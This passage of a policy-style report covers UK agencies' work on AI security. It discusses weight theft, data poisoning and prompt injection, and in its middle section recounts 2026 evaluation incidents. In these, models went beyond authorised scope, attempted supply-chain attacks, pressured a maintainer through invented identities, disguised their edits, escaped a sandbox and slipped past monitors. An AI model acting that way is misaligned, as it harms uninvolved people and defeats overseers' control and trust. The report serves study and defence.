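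It is less clear what the companies discovered. Two days before the warning, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems central to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat. Post-quantum algorithms are the proposed remedy, whereas the NSA referred to systems already in use. Some post-quantum encryption is in use too, so the warning could refer to Anthropic's work, but the agencies may well have had another discovery in mind.

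Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC agreed with the Americans that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Protecting the internal networks of large and complex organisations was harder.

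Britain kept its existing deadlines. The NCSC (2026) told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, and the whole migration is due to finish by 2035. Whitehouse considered this timetable sufficient but said that the NCSC would keep it under review and that organisations able to move sooner should do so. The unchanged dates suggest that the discovery did not greatly alter the NCSC's estimate of the risk. They could also reflect how long large organisations need to replace their encryption, which may make a faster timetable unrealistic.

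### What outsiders can check

NCSC assessments are hard for outsiders to check, and the encryption warning is an extreme example. The agencies will not describe the discovery, so the public has to take their word that it exists, is valid and is not yet dangerous. Intelligence on Chinese intentions is no easier to check, and Beijing denies such accusations. The NCSC also has an interest in the threat being seen as serious. Its job is to persuade organisations to spend more on security, and ten days before the Annual Review the government announced a new AI security centre for it to run in Manchester.

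The NCSC has good reasons for the secrecy. If it published the intelligence behind a judgement, an adversary might work out how GCHQ had obtained it and close off the source. Publishing details of a weakness in widely used encryption would help attackers before defenders had replaced the encryption.

But outsiders can check more than the objection implies. AISI publishes many of its results, so readers have separate evidence about what models can do. Infrawatch, a private company, produced the count of offensive frameworks. The assessments also contain dates and defined probabilities, so readers can later check at least some of the forecasts.

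The agency does not appear so far to have exaggerated the threat to win money or attention. Its analysts expected too little from AI on automation, and in the first two assessments they played down new kinds of attack, although these would have made more alarming headlines. This is modest evidence of good faith, but it does not show that the secret parts of the assessments are accurate.

The objection is therefore strongest for claims about hostile intent and undisclosed discoveries, and weakest for claims about technical capability. The NCSC could answer part of it, without revealing any intelligence, by regularly publishing which of its judgements had come true and how often at each level of the yardstick. Readers could then estimate how far to trust the judgements they cannot check. The May 2025 assessment builds on the one from January 2024 but does not evaluate the earlier forecasts.

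## Protecting AI systems from attack and theft

Many of the attackers of autumn 2026 used open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. A more ambitious attacker could steal a frontier model from its developer and run it without safeguards. Others may instead corrupt a model's training, take control of an application built on it, or extract private data from it. Ordinary cyber security handles some of these threats well and others badly.

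### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are stored as files, which a thief can copy. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024) cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief pays only this running cost. The developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over an open-weight model. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND said that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked.

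Familiar measures such as encryption, access controls and staff vetting are the right kind of defence, but they have to be unusually strong. Encryption protects weights in storage, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to answer a customer's question. A company that sells access to its model also has to keep it online. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees, and blocking one does not stop an attacker from using another. For example, securing a server does little good if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure one.

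The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, so defenders can make theft very slow by putting a physical limit on outgoing data. For example, copying two terabytes over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about six months. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

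RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better. Unlike a model's weights, some of these are small enough for an employee to give away in a short conversation. A rival could use them to train a comparable model without stealing any weights, although it would have to pay for the training.

An attacker can also imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Network security does not prevent this, because the questions arrive through the same service that customers use. Developers can limit how many questions each account can ask and look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker who buys access through several resellers could spread the questions across many accounts.

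### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means putting malicious material into a training dataset to damage a model's performance or change its behaviour, according to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

Ordinary measures protect a dataset once a company has collected it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether anybody has altered the file since the hash was computed, but not whether a web page was already poisoned when the company copied it. Much training data comes from the public web, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

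The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record where and when they got public data, including the web address. These records don't prevent poisoning, but a developer who later learns that a site was poisoned can use them to check whether its model was trained on data from that site.

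In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping all outside data in an isolated area until automated screening and human review are complete. But they concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and that a solution depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

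### Compromised supply chains

An AI developer depends on other companies' chips, cloud services, software and sometimes models. An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach the developer through a product it trusts. Companies can help reduce this risk with established practices, such as vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory of components and verifying digital signatures before installing anything.

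The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023, advise treating third-party models as untrusted code, because loading one can allow an attacker to run commands on the computer. Scanning the file and opening it in isolation reduces that risk. Neither step would reveal harmful behaviour the model learned in training, since the weights are numbers and not readable instructions. Similarly, a signature can prove who supplied the model, but not that the supplier's training data was clean.

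Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even if the computer around them has been compromised. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of these protections depend on the computer's main processor, and chipmakers' commercial security plans do not cover physical attacks. Hardware is slower to fix than software, and new security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

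### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate could hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

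Many security specialists see this as a new version of SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A badly designed website combines its own database command with whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types part of a command can read or change the database. The standard solution is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

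In December 2025 David C argued that language models probably cannot be fixed in this way. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model receives its instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the outside text or training the model to give it less authority, but neither method creates a boundary the model cannot cross. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

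This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. David C wrote only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly mitigated, and a different kind of model might be able to enforce the separation. But an organisation deploying a model now has to plan for the models that exist.

David C advised developers to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage when they do. One simple rule is that a model reading material from an outsider should have no more permissions than the outsider. While an assistant is reading emails from strangers, for example, it should not be able to send payments or open confidential files. Ordinary software can enforce this rule whatever the model outputs. This makes the assistant less convenient, since people often want one because it can read a message and act on it. If the remaining risk is too high,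 David C suggested, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

He also feared a repeat of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software.

### Extraction of private data

A model can reveal information from its training data. In model inversion, an attacker works out sensitive details of that data by analysing the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the data, which could itself be sensitive if the model was trained on, for example, a clinic's records.

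Access controls can keep outsiders from opening the original dataset, but customers can still query the model, so developers can also limit and monitor queries. They can also use differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can affect the result. It offers a guarantee, but the NCSC and its partners warned that such guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply. Leaving sensitive data out of the training set is simpler if the model does not need it.

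A model can also leak data it was never trained on. If an AI agent can search a company's files, an attacker may use prompt injection to make it disclose them. Restricting the agent's permissions would help prevent this, but differential privacy would not.

### The 2023 Guidelines

The NCSC and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the Guidelines with 21 other bodies, which brought the total to 23 from 18 countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that contributed. The advice follows the life of an AI system through four stages:

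- **Secure design.** The organisation trains its staff, works out who might attack the system and asks whether AI is suitable for the task. It restricts what any AI component can do to other systems, which also limits the damage from prompt injection.
- **Secure development.** It checks its suppliers, keeps track of its models, data and prompts, and documents where they came from. It also keeps a record of shortcuts taken to save time, which the agencies expect to be common because AI develops so quickly.
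- **Secure deployment.** It protects the weights and the interface through which customers send questions, publishes hashes so that others can verify the model, and prepares for incidents. It releases the system only after security testing.
- **Secure operation and maintenance.** It monitors what goes into and comes out of the system, treats major updates like new versions and shares what it learns from incidents.

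The non-binding Guidelines mostly apply ordinary good practice to new kinds of asset. They are useful to their main audience, companies that are adding a model to their products. They are less useful for judging whether a frontier developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service. For example, they call for "appropriate" access controls without specifying what would be enough against a given attacker.

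### From the Code of Practice to a European standard

The British government published its Code of Practice on 31 January 2025. It builds on the Guidelines, sets out 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. It also assigns responsibilities more clearly among developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who put it into use, and data custodians, who control the data it depends on. One company can have all three roles.

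The Code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements, which an organisation has to meet only if it wants to claim that it follows the Code, and "should" for recommendations. Academics who build systems purely for research are outside its scope. Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them probably are too, although other government codes may apply to them.

The Code covers model theft only briefly. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". A small firm and a frontier laboratory could interpret this requirement very differently. The Code is more specific about customer access and suggests limiting the rate of queries so that attackers cannot easily copy a model.

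The UK government (2025) wanted the Code to become an international standard and announced that officials would submit it to ETSI, working closely with the NCSC. ETSI published a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 requirements in April 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025). It adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard is based on the Guidelines and the Code.

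National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline did not apply to AI companies, for which a European standard generally becomes compulsory only if a law or contract refers to it. The standard's entry in Estonia's national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

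Contracts may therefore be the more practical way to get AI providers to follow the Code. Under the Code, an organisation that relies on an outside AI provider should make sure the provider follows it too. A large customer, such as a government department, could make this a condition of buying. When the Code came out, ministers were planning "highly targeted legislation" on the most powerful AI systems, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. Such a law could impose duties on frontier developers, which neither the Code nor the ETSI standard does by itself.

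### RAND's security levels

The British documents describe good practice but don't measure how strong a defence is. RAND proposed a scale for measuring this, based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the attackers that a system could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. Each level also requires all the measures of the levels below it.

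| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
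| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight layers |

SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program uses it. The experts strongly agreed that this was an important next step, though the technology was not ready for full-scale use in 2024.

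They agreed much less about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. They also disagreed over whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The lower levels are therefore better supported than the higher ones, where much of the evidence is secret and the defences are largely untested. RAND accordingly writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the relevant attackers, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

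### Where developers stand

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is an attempt to reach that level. It was produced by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although they did not necessarily endorse the contents.

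The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This strongly suggests that frontier developers had not reached SL5 when the draft appeared in March 2026, but it does not show which lower level each had reached. RAND intended its levels as a guide, not a compliance scheme, so a company's claim to meet one is mostly its own judgement unless outsiders have checked it.

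The draft shows how difficult the last step is. It assumes an attack with the equivalent of about 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge. To withstand that, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in small enclaves on that network, each in a single building, with physical limits on how much data could leave. These measures could also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. But they might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which is a serious disadvantage for companies competing to build the largest models.

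### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

In November 2024, Pat McFadden announced Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which would study these problems with an initial £8.22 million of government money. Sims, in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*, lists its partners as GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, two government departments, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. The government invited industry to add money and hoped to work with the Five Eyes countries and NATO allies.

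Collaboration between universities and GCHQ could be valuable because university researchers can study why models are vulnerable and publish what they find, while GCHQ and the NCSC know more about what hostile states are trying to do. Secrecy may limit the exchange, since researchers cannot easily publish work that depends on classified information.

The initial funding was about an eighth of AISI's annual budget in 2026, enough for a good deal of university research but not for the hardware or secure buildings that SL5 would require. The launch announcement is evidence of which problems the government took seriously, but it set out no research targets or publication plans and gives no basis for judging what the laboratory has since achieved.

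### What a British agency can do for American models

Most leading frontier developers are American and keep their models mainly in the United States, which limits what GCHQ can do to protect them. Staff vetting is one example. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers as possible remedies. The American government controls most of those remedies for American staff and buildings.

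GCHQ is better placed to help by providing intelligence. Its staff might learn from foreign communications that a state was planning to steal a model, which the developer would be unlikely to discover on its own. GCHQ could probably use its advisory function to warn the developer directly. It could also pass the information to the NSA, which would make more sense if the developer already worked with American agencies.

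*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It proposes, among other things, that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. Several of its researchers work for Irregular, whose testing business could profit from some of the recommendations, though less obviously from this one. The proposal suggests that sharing was inadequate in mid-2026, though not that there was none.

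The clearest public evidence that Britain helps protect models comes from its guidance and testing. American developers contributed to the 2023 Guidelines, and AISI's red team tells companies how it got past their safeguards. That work makes models harder to misuse but does little to prevent theft of the weights. Neither the Guidelines nor the announcement of the laboratory mentions GCHQ or the NCSC defending a developer's network or giving it classified warnings. This omission is weak evidence that no such help exists, because an agency that learned of a planned theft would want to protect its source, and the company would have little reason to disclose that it was a target.

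British agencies have more scope where American companies operate in Britain. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure shortly before it announced the laboratory, so protecting the sites that run frontier models is partly a domestic task. British offices matter too, because the draft SL5 standard applies the same requirements to a remote office connected to the protected network as to the main site.

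## When models under test act on real systems

A cyber evaluation can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Testers give a model tools and a target, switch off its safeguards to measure its full ability, and sometimes connect it to the internet. The model may then attack systems other than the target, including those of outsiders. This happened several times in 2026, and AISI was one of the testers.

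### AISI's July 2026 runs

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in any of their 44 runs. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

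In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent submitted the code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

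GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. According to OpenAI (2026), the model used a credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible and put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

AISI had some warning, because its 21 July report on cheating had found that every model it tested sometimes tried to reach the goal by a forbidden or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The runs with open internet access began four days after AISI's report. AISI acknowledged that it had judged this access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

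Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents of that summer were a stunt to advertise the developers' models. That is hard to believe of AISI's case, because AISI sells no models, it disclosed its own mistakes in its report, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

### Misuse, accident and unsanctioned action

The test incidents of 2026 were accidents or unsanctioned actions. None was misuse, since the testers wanted attacks only on simulated targets. In an accident, the model follows its instructions as far as it can tell, but a mistake in the set-up exposes a real system to it. In an unsanctioned action, the model goes beyond what its operator authorised, usually to complete a task. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity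 Challenges*.

The incident at Irregular was the closest to a pure accident. Its staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. The fictional target also had the same name as a real website, and OpenAI's model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human error.

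Anthropic disclosed three incidents with a similar cause. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that the instructions in those tests also put no limit on where the models could look for the hidden information. A set-up mistake explains much less of what happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them then took part in an unsanctioned attack on the platform.

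AISI's case is harder to classify. No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed test environment. The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some systems that they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going outside the range. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which fairly describes AISI's own part. But Mythos 5 also went outside the range in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

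Mythos 5's part would also count as an accident if the model had mistaken a real maintainer for a fictional one. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI's researchers tested whether it had made this mistake by restarting the task from just before the attack, with every outside system simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that they added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

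After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked after giving the same kind of answer, though how much a model's answers differed from its behaviour depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

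Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks. But they had little information about its training, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

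The model's behaviour is firmer evidence. An honest mistake should have disappeared once the notes contradicted it, so Mythos 5's behaviour is better described as unsanctioned action, even though AISI's mistakes made it possible. Better instructions can prevent many accidents, but they did not reliably stop Mythos 5. Cutting off access to real systems would prevent both accidents and unsanctioned action.

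### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a test for this behaviour that could not affect anyone outside it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 invented cyber challenges and used other AI models to simulate every response from the network. Most scenarios began with notes saying that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The notes did not suggest a supply-chain attack.

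A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, carried out such an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about 8%, which would still be too many on the live internet. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

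The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that Astra may have attacked because it had recognised the simulation. In AISI's later analysis, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks, but reply that the attacks broke the instructions anyway and that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. The 29.2% figure is therefore good evidence that Astra would exceed its scope in a test, but it does not show how often the released model would do so with safeguards on.

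OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI. Both could be right, because AISI chose situations likely to provoke this failure, and a model can behave worse in those situations even if it behaves better in most others.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on the same kind of test. Their figures for OpenAI's models differ slightly from the September figures.

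| Model | Runs with an attempted out-of-scope attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
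| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows why a zero is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see a workable attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also ambiguous, because those models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

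### Who responded, and what the NCSC said

AISI dealt with the July incident largely by itself. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. The first unsanctioned actions had taken place about three days before the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, the day before both organisations published their accounts. AISI also arranged an independent review by METR.

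AISI mentions the NCSC's general guidance but describes no role for the agency in containing the incident. The NCSC responded publicly that August with a statement from Ollie Whitehouse, who called the recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks". He said that developers and users of AI needed strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

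The July incident supports him. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity late, and a cautious maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Real-time oversight can also fail. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. That system reviewed activity afterwards, but a live monitor that relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake. Restricting what a model can reach is more reliable because it works regardless of what the model writes.

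AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it promised live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution within its scope. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes Schneier as calling these lessons "good". Testing without internet access, as in the Zero Energy tests, is somewhat less realistic because a real attacker can download tools and look things up.

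### Incident plans and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Kanishka Narayan set out the government's wider response in a speech on 12 October 2026. Besides the joint work by DCMS, the NCSC and AISI on containing incidents involving AI agents, he announced a cross-government programme on cyber-attacks under the security minister, Dan Jarvis. A National Cyber Action Plan was to follow "soon".

He also proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI-powered threats and "loss-of-control" risks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, and ensuring that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes the government as only "looking at" such measures. The bill was in the House of Lords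 in October and not yet law.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the announcement committed the government to very little. "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," she told ITPro. She said the government was only considering incident reporting, and that it might apply to operators of essential services that are attacked rather than to AI companies.

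Narayan's speech contains only a partial answer. He promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but gave no date, and he asked developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, but it cannot enforce them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the focus on reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation".

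Polo's most important point is about who must report. In the July incident, AISI's agents targeted an open-source maintainer and other GitHub users, none of whom clearly runs an essential service, so a rule that covered only operators of essential services would probably not have required a report. Such a rule is even less suited to near misses, because the intended victim may never notice a failed attack, while the tester or developer has the full record of what the model did.

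A reporting duty on developers and testers would fill that gap, but only for incidents they detect. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took months to come to light. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents while they ran.

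## Using frontier models to defend networks

Organisations can use frontier models to find flaws in their own software as well as in other people's. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that the British government was using them to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). GC3 published the most detailed account of this work the same month. Its pilot is good evidence that models can find flaws cheaply but weaker evidence that organisations can repair them quickly, and it did not test whether AI can stop an attack in progress.

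### What a model does for a defender

The simplest use is searching code for flaws. A traditional scanner compares code with known bad patterns, such as a password left in a file. A model can also infer what the code is meant to do and detect where it does something else, so it can find flaws that match no known pattern.

Some flaws appear only when defenders examine several services together. For example, one system might check a user's identity and pass their reference number to another, which releases the file for any number it receives. Each system works as its developers intended, but anyone who could reach the second one directly could read other people's files. According to the UK government's case study, GC3's teams found that models could trace vulnerabilities from one service to another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

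The defender then has to rank the findings, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is less urgent than one on a public website. A model can gather the evidence for this ranking and draft a fix for each flaw. Developers still have to check that the fix works and doesn't break the service.

A model can also monitor a live network. It reads logs and alerts, connects related events and summarizes for an analyst what seems to have happened. With enough permissions, it could disconnect a suspicious computer by itself. Errors are more serious here than in code searches, where a false finding wastes a developer's time. Disconnecting the wrong machine could interrupt a hospital's work.

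AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article by AISI and the NCSC on using frontier models to defend networks. They divided the uses into strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. They also advised organisations to lay the foundations now, to help "retain a defender advantage" as models improve.

### How the GC3 pilot worked

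GC3 held weekly sessions for a month in which it gave teams from nine government organisations access to models and let them build their own tools. Each week the participants noted what had worked and built on it.

The scans covered only public code. British departments publish new source code by default unless they have a specific reason not to. Published code has already been through security checks, so departments could send it to a model's developer with little further review, but attackers can read it too.

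One team built a chain of six AI agents, each of which examined and challenged the previous one's work. One agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A team member then checked the results, dealt with the false alarms and confirmed that each flaw was really exposed.

Another team started with traditional scanners, which produced a ranked list of possible problems. A model used these as leads and checked the source code against standard catalogues of common weaknesses. Further agents then looked for ways an attacker could combine separate findings, because two flaws that seem minor separately can be serious together. A final stage judged whether each finding was viable.

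A third department turned an audit of hundreds of its services into five "Skills", which are reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude models. Different staff could then run the same checks on every repository. This makes the results more consistent, but checks based on a past audit probably work best on the kinds of flaw the auditors already knew about.

GC3 concluded that models produced the strongest results when given narrow tasks within a structured process. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports that a similar Microsoft system used more than 100 specialised agents and found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. Some agents argued for and against each finding, and others tried to trigger the flaw. GC3 did not describe this last step. Triggering a flaw is better evidence than a second model's opinion, since two models may make the same mistake.

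### What the 407 findings show

The critical findings included flaws that could have let attackers bypass a login, see private data or run their own commands. In one case, an outsider could have taken over an automated process for handling code changes, which might have exposed credentials and let the attacker tamper with the code.

GC3 spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. This is very cheap, but the figure excludes the participants' time, and not all of the findings were new. GC3 did not publish how many findings were critical or previously unknown, or the rate of false alarms. It also reported no comparison with scanners working alone, so the pilot does not show how much the models added.

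Checking findings may well cost more than searching for them. If a specialist needed two hours to check each one, 407 findings would keep one person busy for about 20 working weeks. GC3 found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. Badly planned searches used tokens on unimportant targets, and weak filtering left the extra work to already stretched security teams. GC3 therefore chose targets carefully and removed low-confidence findings before a person saw them. The best findings still relied heavily on human experts, who broke the problem into parts and supplied the wider context.

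The methods GC3's teams used mattered more than their choice of model. With a good design, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well, which matched AISI's research. This is useful for a government that may lose access to the newest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* raised this concern after an American export ban that June.

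The same article opens by claiming that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", but GC3 claimed less. It said that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched critical and high-risk issues that they judged exploitable. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. It did not say how many flaws departments had repaired in total or how long the repairs took. Every finding still had to go through the departments' normal repair process, and GC3 listed "Finding isn't the same as fixing" among its lessons.

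A later figure on repair times comes from a different programme, the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan said that the service had helped to cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He did not attribute the improvement to AI, so the figure is not evidence that AI sped up repairs. He presented the use of frontier models across government systems as the next step, which he would lead with the security minister and the cyber minister at DCMS.

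GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that is not public. Departments will presumably need to review that code more carefully before they share it with a model's developer, so this phase may be slower and more expensive.

### Cyber Shield

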